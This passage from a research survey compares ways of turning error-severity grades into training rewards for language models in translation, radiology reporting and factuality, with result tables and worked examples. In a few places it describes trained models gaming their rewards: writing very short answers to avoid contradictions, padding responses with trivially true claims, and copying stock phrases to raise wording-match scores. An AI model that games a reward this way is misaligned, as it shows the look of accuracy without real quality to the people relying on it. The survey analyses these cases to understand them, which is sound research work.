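The main experiments compared token-level rewards with a single reward per translation. Both rewards below come from xCOMET's predicted severities, and the scores are again COMET22. Tower and Gemma are larger language models:

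| Test | Fine-tuning only | One reward per translation | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2018, NLLB | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| German–English 2018, NLLB | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| English–French 2017, NLLB | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| French–English 2017, NLLB | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| English–German 2024, NLLB | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| English–German 2024, Tower | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
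| English–German 2024, Gemma | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Severity information helped in all seven tests when it was spread over tokens, but barely helped as a single reward for the whole translation. Token-level rewards were not enough by themselves. Those based on BLEU, which counts word sequences that match a human translation, scored about the same as fine-tuning in most tests, as did those based on xCOMET's error spans with the binary map.

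In English–French, chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, fell from 67.6 to 60.1 under the successful map, while every other score rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that token-level training gives too little weight to character-level accuracy, but the drop is still hard to explain because token-level training with BLEU left chrF at 67.6.

Human ratings showed a smaller difference between the models than COMET22 scores did. Two professional translators scored 200 translations from the 2018 English–German test on a 100-point scale. One gave the token-level model 66.9 and the sentence-level model 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. On the 2024 test with Tower, the token-level model averaged 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-level model, and its advantage was larger on long texts. The sentence-level model in these ratings used xCOMET's ordinary quality score, so the two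 models differed in their use of severity as well as in the unit (token or sentence).

In *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a preference pair consists of two translations with the same opening, so the comparison is very fine-grained, but it records only which continuation is better. *PAMT* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for translation, includes a prompt instructing a judge to list up to five of the most serious errors in each sentence, with an MQM category and a severity for each.

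The quality of such lists is still a problem. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested automatic evaluators on annotations with a five-level severity scale. Two of them, GEMBA-MQM and MQM-AE, found only 40 and 43 per cent of the errors in the top two levels. Of the errors they labelled severe, 51 and 64 per cent matched a major error in the annotations. A model trained on such judgements would get full reward for many serious mistakes. Even within translation, severity scales don't always match one to one. To convert the five levels to MQM, *Beyond Prompts* treats levels 2 and 3 as minor and 4 and 5 as major, and drops level 1 because MQM has no equivalent.

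### Clinical significance in radiology reports

In radiology, the usual distinction is between clinically significant and insignificant errors. *GREEN* (2024) introduced a model that compares a generated report with a radiologist's, lists the errors of each kind and gives an overall score. The model's error categories include false findings and comparisons that the radiologist's report does not make.

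*GREEN* compares its model's count of significant errors in each report with the counts of six experts. The average difference per report ranged from 0.715 errors for the closest expert to 1.485 for the furthest. If those two experts assessed the same reports, their counts must have differed from each other by at least 0.77 errors per report on average. So experts can reach quite different totals even when they count only significant errors.

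A metric of this kind can affect preference training without changing the loss. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) generates many reports for CT scans, uses GREEN to score them against the original reports, and applies DPO to train the model to favour the highest-scoring ones. If one report contains a single significant error and another contains three insignificant ones, a plain error count would rank the first higher, while a metric that counts only significant errors would rank the second higher. Severity grading can therefore change which report is labelled as chosen, but standard DPO does not then use the size of the score difference.

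Reducing one kind of hallucination does not necessarily make reports safer. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used DPO to stop a model from mentioning earlier examinations that it had never seen. Experts reviewed reports on 33 studies from the original model and from three DPO runs with different values of a setting called γ:

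| Model | Reports that mention an earlier examination | Reports with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 21 |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 8 | 21 |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 6 | 28 |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 6 | 23 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Invented examinations became rarer in every run, but significant errors did not. In the run with γ = 0.5, the number of reports with significant errors rose by seven, which the paper calls a slight loss of accuracy. The rise could be partly chance, since there were only 33 studies. Still, this run would have tied for first on a benchmark that counted only invented examinations.

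### MMedPO's clinical weights

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) weights each preference pair in the DPO loss by a clinical grade. It uses two kinds of preference pair for medical images. In the first, the chosen response is the correct answer or report, and the rejected one contains medical errors that the model produced or GPT-4o inserted. In the second, both responses have the same text, but the rejected one is paired with a copy of the image in which noise hides the diseased area.

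For the first kind, several medical language models grade the rejected response from 0 to 1. Each is given the previous score and can accept it or propose another. If they reach no consensus after five rounds, the average score becomes the grade. For the second kind, the weight depends on an image tool's confidence that it has found the diseased area, so it measures the reliability of the training pair rather than the seriousness of an error.

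Even for the first grade, the graders are prompted to judge the answer's clinical value, especially its relevance and specificity, rather than its harm. They see neither the image nor the correct answer, so they cannot identify which part of the answer is false or judge what it might do to a patient. Zhu and colleagues wanted to give less weight to absurd errors, such as a gallstone in the lung, because a model can easily distinguish them from correct answers and learns little from them. On HSA-DPO's scale, the same gallstone would probably be a major error because it is wholly fabricated.

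Zhu and colleagues limit the weights to between 0.75 and 1.25, so the heaviest pair counts at most 1.67 times as much as the lightest. Their published formula is

$$s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, after which they clip $s'$ to the permitted range. Taken literally, this gives every pair the same weight. The original score $s$ never exceeds 1, so $s'$ is never positive, and clipping raises it to 0.75 every time. They presumably rescaled the scores to have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, which would produce weights on both sides of 1.

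Unlike the translation work, *MMedPO* includes a direct ablation of the weight. SLAKE and VQA-RAD consist of questions about medical images, while IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR test the writing of chest X-ray reports. Higher scores are better:

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, no weights | 55.65 | 47.23 | 10.95 | 6.55 |
| False answers, weights | 57.62 | 48.67 | 15.66 | 6.58 |
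| Noisy images, no weights | 60.59 | 45.94 | 19.30 | 7.17 |
| Noisy images, weights | 60.88 | 46.97 | 25.00 | 7.24 |

The weighted runs did better in all eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues report average relative improvements of 2.3 per cent on questions and 18.5 per cent on reports, but nearly all of the 18.5 per cent comes from IU-Xray. On MIMIC-CXR, the improvement was at most 0.07 points.

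The report scores are also weak evidence of medical accuracy, because they come from BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure how closely the wording matches a reference report. "No pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" differ by one word, but only the second means a collapsed lung. A model could score much higher by copying radiologists' standard phrases while making the same serious mistakes.

The second row of the ablation table seems to combine two different runs. Zhu and colleagues separately compared weights from one medical model with weights from several. The row's SLAKE score matches the run with several models, while its other three scores match the run with one. Using the one-model score for SLAKE as well reduces the improvement on that benchmark from 1.97 points to 0.44.

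Switching from one grader to several changes the grades but keeps the same pairs and permitted range of weights. This switch raised the SLAKE score from 56.09 to 57.53, the VQA-RAD score from 48.67 to 51.14, and each report score by less than 0.3 points, which suggests that the content of the grades matters. However, VQA-RAD has only 451 test questions, so a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

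### Carrying weights from one field to another

The same error can get quite different grades depending on what the scale measures. Read literally, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Error | Change to the viewer's picture (HSA-DPO) | Damage to meaning (MQM) | Risk to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red bicycle instead of a green one | Minor | Major | None |
| Fluid around the left lung instead of the right | Minor or moderate | Major | Significant |
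| An accurate but clumsy phrase | No error | Minor | None |

MMedPO's graders might also give a high score to an answer that names the wrong lung, but only because the answer is relevant and specific, and they might give the same score to an answer that names the correct one.

MQM's weights do not carry over naturally to a hallucination scale. Most minor errors in MQM leave the facts intact, whereas even the lowest grade in HSA-DPO means something is false. The ratio between MQM's weights of 1 and 5 was chosen largely to separate poor style from wrong content, so a developer who copied it would be using it to separate two kinds of wrong content.

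The effect of a ratio also depends on how common each grade is. In Freitag and colleagues' data, 12.1 per cent of English–German errors and 46.7 per cent of Chinese–English errors were major. If major errors had a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1, major errors would carry 41 per cent of the total weight for English–German and 81 per cent for Chinese–English.

The effect of a severity score also depends on the form of the loss. MQM adds up penalties after the translation is finished, so a penalty of 25 only makes the score worse. Using 25 as the multiplier on HSA-DPO's rejected term would correct the most severe errors strongly at first and then hardly at all. With $\beta = 0.1$, the initial push against a response would be 25 times as strong as in plain DPO. But if the response's log-ratio fell to just −4 while the chosen response's stayed at zero, the push would drop to about 0.0001,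 compared with 0.04 in plain DPO.

Developers can still borrow the way Freitag and colleagues set their weights. They defined the grades first, then tried a range of weights and kept the one that best served their purpose. In training, the purpose is to reduce serious errors, so the equivalent test would be to train models with several ratios and have people count the remaining errors at each grade. Ramos and colleagues came closest to this with their five maps, but compared the resulting models only by overall quality scores.

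## Two grades, three grades or a continuous score

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on the same hallucination data while changing only the number of severity grades. In Xiao and colleagues' HSA-DPO ablation, the coarse and fine-grained feedback came from different judges. Xu and colleagues' HD-DPO ablation varied the spacing of three values, not their number. Wang's coarsening test involved no training. The remaining evidence is indirect, since it comes from other tasks and from methods that score whether statements are true, not how serious the errors are.

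Two experiments on other tasks did vary the number of levels. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes training a small model to locate elements on a computer screen, with rewards that took two, four, six or eight values between −1 and 1. Its average scores across three benchmarks were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8 respectively, so the extra levels made almost no difference. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate whether solutions to problems were correct. Its average accuracy over 16 attempts was 0.56 with a 4-point scale and 0.37 with a 10-point scale, but it was slightly less likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts with the 4-point scale. The model writes its own ratings, and its reward depends on the difference between them, so the longer scale probably changed the task as well as the reward.

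Most of the evidence on factual errors comes from online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and each response receives a reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

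Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A coarse reward produces such ties more often than a fine one.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue for a binary reward. Their method searches a set of web pages collected for each prompt and gives the eight most relevant passages to a judge, Qwen3-32B. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the response and the passages, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also gets 1.

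They compared this reward with VeriScore, a continuous score that splits a response into claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports. In the table, the hallucination rate for long answers is the percentage of claims that are wrong, and for short answers it is the percentage of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare responses to general instructions, and it is one of the ten skill tests in the last column:

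| Model and reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval (higher is better) | Ten skill tests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
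| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The binary reward reduced hallucinations more with both models and did less damage to other skills. The 8B model made far fewer incorrect claims but almost as many correct ones. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55 per cent of the time. Wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, while the published rates imply that correct answers fell by only about two.

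Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A response with ten claims, one of them false, scores 0.90 on VeriScore. Adding ten trivially true claims while keeping the false one raises the score to 0.95, but the binary reward stays at 0 until the false claim is removed. A continuous score therefore rewards changes of style that leave the error in place. In their examples, the model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer, more general text, and they also describe a tendency to add true but irrelevant statements.

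Rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good response should contain, have a similar problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that rewarding responses for the weighted share of a checklist they covered made them longer and less accurate. When the reward also required each part of the response to be necessary and correct, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one on a medical benchmark rose from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that adding up credit for separate criteria improved coverage but made responses less appropriate than the untrained model's.

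Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues help separate the effect of the number of levels from other differences between the rewards. In one, they converted VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5. The model still lost quality on general instructions, so using two levels is not enough by itself to prevent that loss. With this threshold, a response can get full marks even if almost half its claims are unsupported, so padding can still raise the reward.

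They also had the judge from the binary reward rate factuality from 0 to 10. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to varying only the number of levels in a reward for factual accuracy. The 0-to-10 rating gave a worse balance between hallucinations and general quality, which they attribute to the judge's preference for certain styles. But the judge's question had also changed, from whether the response contradicts the evidence to how factual it is overall. They published this result only as a point on a graph.

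The evidence that the binary reward preserves other skills also has a weakness. Chen and colleagues planned to stop a run if any skill score fell by more than 10 per cent, so they partly selected the binary model for keeping its skills. The VeriScore model lost 23 per cent on AlpacaEval, so either they did not apply the rule to it or its score fell that far between two checks. The binary reward can also be exploited. When they weakened the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model learned to write very short responses, which contain few contradictions.

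### Where the line falls

A stricter binary reward had much worse side effects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a response 1 only if the judge found every factual sentence supported. Chen and colleagues' judge ignores a claim on which the evidence is silent, whereas this reward drops to 0 because of it. The next table compares the strict reward with a mixed one, which gives half its weight to the same all-or-nothing test, 40 per cent to a checklist of required information and 10 per cent to a comparison with the untrained model's response:

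| Model and reward | Fully supported responses | Checklist score | Claims per response | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, strict | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, strict | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
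| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mixed | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

The strict reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported responses, but both models left out much more of what the question required. Wang and colleagues conclude that all-or-nothing rewards for support make answers safer but less complete, and that softer combinations work better. But their mixed reward still has only two levels for factual support. It works better because it also rewards content, so it is not evidence that errors need more grades.

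The difference between the two binary rewards matters at least as much as the fact that both are binary. A developer who reduces a severity scale to two grades faces the same kind of choice about where to draw the line. A line between "no error" and "minor" penalises every error and may lead the model to omit useful detail. A line between "minor" and "major" leaves minor errors unpunished but lets the model keep details that it sometimes gets slightly wrong.

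### A third outcome

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a binary reward with a three-level one. The binary reward gives a correct answer 1 and anything else −1, so an abstention counts as an error. The three-level reward gives abstentions 0 instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets.

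If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With a reward of $a$ for abstaining, answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Under the binary reward, $a = -1$ and answering always pays, however poor the guess. With $a = 0$, answering pays only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Wei and colleagues also trained models with $a = -0.5$ and $a = 0.5$. These are the results on CRAG for the Llama model, which could consult retrieved documents:

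| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if $p$ exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The untrained model abstained on about 8 per cent of the questions, and the binary reward almost eliminated these abstentions. Adding a middle level at −0.5 reduced wrong answers by 12.6 points and correct answers by only 2.6. Raising that level from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by more than it reduced wrong ones. The last three rows all use three levels, but their error rates range from 15.8 to 26.9 per cent, so the value of the middle level also matters.

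GRPO produces this behaviour by comparing responses within a group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward is −1 for every response and provides no training signal, while the three-level reward makes abstaining more likely. The advantage formula discourages abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging it. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the mean reward is −5/8, so the abstention still has a positive advantage.

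The main measure, truthfulness, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average three-level reward, which gives models trained on that reward an advantage. The separate rates of correct and wrong answers are more informative. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the Llama model with retrieved documents gave 52.2 per cent correct and 47.7 per cent wrong answers after binary training, and 44.4 and 18.8 per cent after three-level training. Three-level training therefore avoided almost four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost.

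Chen and colleagues got frequent abstentions from a reward with only two levels because they put abstentions in the same class as correct answers. Their reward alone never makes answering better than abstaining, since an abstention always gets 1. The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the model answering. The "binary" rewards in the two papers therefore create opposite incentives, and neither result can be generalised to all two-level rewards.

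An abstention is also different from a mild hallucination. The third level helped because it separated abstentions from hallucinations, which the developers wanted to treat differently, and because the model could abstain instead of hallucinating. A third severity grade would separate two kinds of false statement. To benefit, the model would have to learn to hedge or omit the uncertain claims that would do most harm if false, which is harder to learn than a general habit of abstaining.

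### The case for denser rewards

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, make the opposite argument to Chen and colleagues. They hold that a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer contributes to hallucinations in models that reason step by step, because it gives too little guidance. Their method checks every sentence of the reasoning against evidence. A sentence $z_j$ scores 1 if the evidence implies it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The response's reward is then

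$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The sentence scores also correct the advantages. If a response has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, that sentence gets the negative of the response's advantage.

The theoretical argument concerns the noise in the gradient. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer and $g$ the gradient of a correct answer's log-probability. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a sampled response contributes $g$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Its contribution has mean $pg$ and variance $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$, so the ratio of the noise to the signal is

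$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\|g\|}{p\,\|g\|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This ratio is 1 when half the answers are correct, 3 when a tenth are and almost 10 when a hundredth are. The variance itself shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, although Li and Ng's theorem states that it is extremely high for small $p$. Learning becomes unstable because the variance shrinks more slowly than the square of the signal. Li and Ng add that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no reward and therefore no gradient, so it cannot improve.

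Li and Ng's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers on the HaluEval benchmark from 48.0 to 83.0 per cent, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 58.4 per cent. In an ablation, which they report only as curves, the full method did better than both GRPO with the answer reward alone and GRPO with the averaged sentence scores added. The ablation tests the unit of annotation more than the number of grades, because the sentence scores add information about the reasoning that the answer reward does not contain.

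### When each argument holds

Which argument applies depends largely on how often the model writes an error-free response. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. Only 12 per cent of responses are error-free, and 35 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no error-free response. If the chance per claim is 80 per cent, 91 per cent of groups contain none. An all-or-nothing reward gives every response in such a group 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A count of errors would still separate the better responses from the worse ones.

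Chen and colleagues probably avoided this problem because their judge was lenient. It checked only for contradictions with eight passages, so it missed many errors, and some responses in most groups probably passed. Their models could also get the reward by abstaining or leaving out doubtful claims. Li and Ng's models had to find the right answer to a difficult question, and a shorter or more cautious response could not replace it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which dense rewards speed up learning but may miss the overall quality of a response.

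Garg and colleagues found a further risk of using denser rewards with GRPO when they trained a model to assess solutions: training can reinforce failed responses. If most responses in a group are very bad, a less bad one gets an above-average reward, so training makes it more likely. In one example, a failed response with a reward of −1 was reinforced because its group's mean was −1.125. In a batch from early in training, 18 per cent of responses were failures with above-average rewards. Garg and colleagues prevented this by keeping the baseline (the mean that GRPO subtracts) from falling below the threshold for a correct response. Average accuracy then fell by about 1.5 points on the kind of task used in training, and rose by 1.5 and 0.2 points on the other kind.

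With severity grades, reinforcing a response that contains a minor error may sometimes be useful. If a model invents a court case in seven responses out of eight and gets a judge's middle name wrong in the eighth, making the eighth more likely is progress. This becomes a problem once the model can write a response without errors but rarely does, because training then reinforces the small errors.

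Both arguments are much weaker when the preference pairs are fixed, as in DPO. Every pair has a chosen and a rejected response, so it produces a gradient even if the model would almost never write a clean response. Padding also no longer earns partial credit. The remaining trade-off is between information and error. A finer scale can separate more pairs and weight them more precisely, but only if the judge's extra distinctions are accurate.

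The scale still affects the choice of pairs. Chen and colleagues built DPO pairs from the responses with the highest and lowest VeriScores among eight, and excluded pairs that differed in length by 10 per cent or more. They did not build pairs from the binary reward, apparently because for too many prompts all the responses received the same reward. DPO lowered the 8B model's hallucination rate for long answers to 53.4 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for reinforcement learning on VeriScore. So a continuous score is useful for finding two responses that clearly differ, even if it makes a poor reward.

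### Binary labels for fixed pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, put two-level labels into DPO itself. Their method, F-DPO, starts with ordinary preference pairs, in which the preferred response may be fluent but false. GPT-4o-mini labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination. If the chosen response is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin from the preference gap:

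$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w))\big)$$

After the swaps, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 when only the rejected response is false and 0 when the two labels are equal. Pairs with equal labels train exactly as in plain DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with synthetic errors, and set $\lambda$ to 100. GPT-4o-mini then rated the trained models' responses from 0 to 10, and a rating below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent, with the separate effects of the swaps and the margin for five of the models:

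| Model | Untrained | Plain DPO | Swaps only | Margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | – | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | – | 30.0 |

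Plain DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, presumably because many of its pairs favoured confident errors. F-DPO did better than plain DPO on every model, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates well. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its assessments and human ones on a sample. On TruthfulQA, which does not depend on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent with F-DPO and fell to 47.2 with plain DPO.

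The margin is 200 times the largest one that Alqahtani and colleagues used. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it shifts the argument of the logistic function by 10, so the gradient factor of a pair with different labels starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5 and stays above 0.9 until the preference gap reaches 78. Such pairs therefore keep nearly their full weight in the gradient for most or all of training. F-DPO's results suggest that a margin of this size can have a large effect.

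The run with the margin alone may have worked because the margin suppressed harmful pairs as well as strengthening useful ones. In the harmful pairs, the chosen response is false and the rejected one is factual, so without swaps $h_l - h_w$ is −1. If Chaduvula and colleagues applied the formula as written, it added 100 to the gap of these pairs and reduced their gradient to almost nothing. The published ablations do not include a control run with one fixed margin for every pair.

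Finer grades could help most with pairs whose binary labels are equal. About 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs contain two false responses, and F-DPO keeps their original order even if the preferred response has the more serious error. When Chaduvula and colleagues removed these pairs, hallucinations increased in three of the five models they tested and decreased in the other two, so keeping the pairs in their original order had no consistent effect. Severity grades could be used to reorder them so that the response with the milder error is preferred, but nobody seems to have tested this.

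### Degrees of preference

Researchers who train reward models on general preferences have long used more than two levels. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had annotators rate how much better the preferred response was, from negligibly to significantly, and used a larger margin in the reward model's loss for stronger preferences. They found that the margin improved the model's accuracy on helpfulness, especially for responses that clearly differed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. This applies the pair weight from the comparison of loss functions to a reward model.

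Soft preference labels express degree as a probability. If $q$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response, the DPO loss and its derivative become

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\big(q - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

The gradient on a soft-labelled pair reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ equals $q$, and reverses if the gap $\Delta$ grows further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is about 11 for $q = 0.75$ and 29 for $q = 0.95$. A soft label therefore gives each pair its own target gap, whereas a pair weight only scales the pair's gradient.

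These methods suit cases in which labellers disagree or find the choice close. They are less suited to corrected responses, for which $q$ would be close to 1 however serious the error. A developer could still set $q$ according to severity, but $q$ would no longer be a measured probability. This would also train the model to keep some preference for the response with a trivial error, because the target gap is finite.

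### Ranking two flawed answers

Suppose a model writes three long answers to a question about a medicine, each with 20 claims. Answer A gives a dose ten times too high and is otherwise correct. Answer B gets four trivial details wrong, such as the year the medicine was approved and the spelling of its inventor's name. Answer C has no errors. The table scores them in four ways, and the last column gives the GRPO advantages if the three answers form a group:

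| Score | A | B | C | Better of A and B | Advantages of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 1 | tie | −0.71, −0.71, +1.41 |
| Share of correct claims | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | A | +0.39, −1.37, +0.98 |
| Severity penalty, trivial 1 and grave 3 | −3 | −4 | 0 | A | −0.39, −0.98, +1.37 |
| Severity penalty, trivial 1 and grave 5 | −5 | −4 | 0 | B | −0.93, −0.46, +1.39 |

Rewarding the share of correct claims gives the answer with the dangerous dose a positive advantage, so training makes that answer more likely. The binary reward avoids this but treats the overdose and the misspelt name as equally bad. Severity grades distinguish the two answers, but weights of 1 and 3 still rank the dangerous one higher. Answer B ranks higher only if the penalty for a grave error is more than four times the penalty for a trivial one. The last two rows use the same number of grades and differ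 only in the spacing between them.

With fixed pairs, all four scores would make C the chosen response over either A or B. A binary margin would be the same for both pairs, while a severity margin would require a larger gap between C and A than between C and B. If the training data contain A and B without C, the score determines which one the model learns to prefer. Binary labels cannot rank the two, and a count of errors would rank A higher despite its overdose.

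Ranking the two answers correctly also depends on the judge's accuracy. With weights of 1 and 5, grading one of B's trivial errors as grave raises B's penalty from 4 to 8 and puts A ahead. If the judge has an independent 15 per cent chance of making this mistake on each trivial error, it will do so at least once in 48 per cent of answers like B. The mistake would not change a binary score or a simple count, because neither uses the grades.
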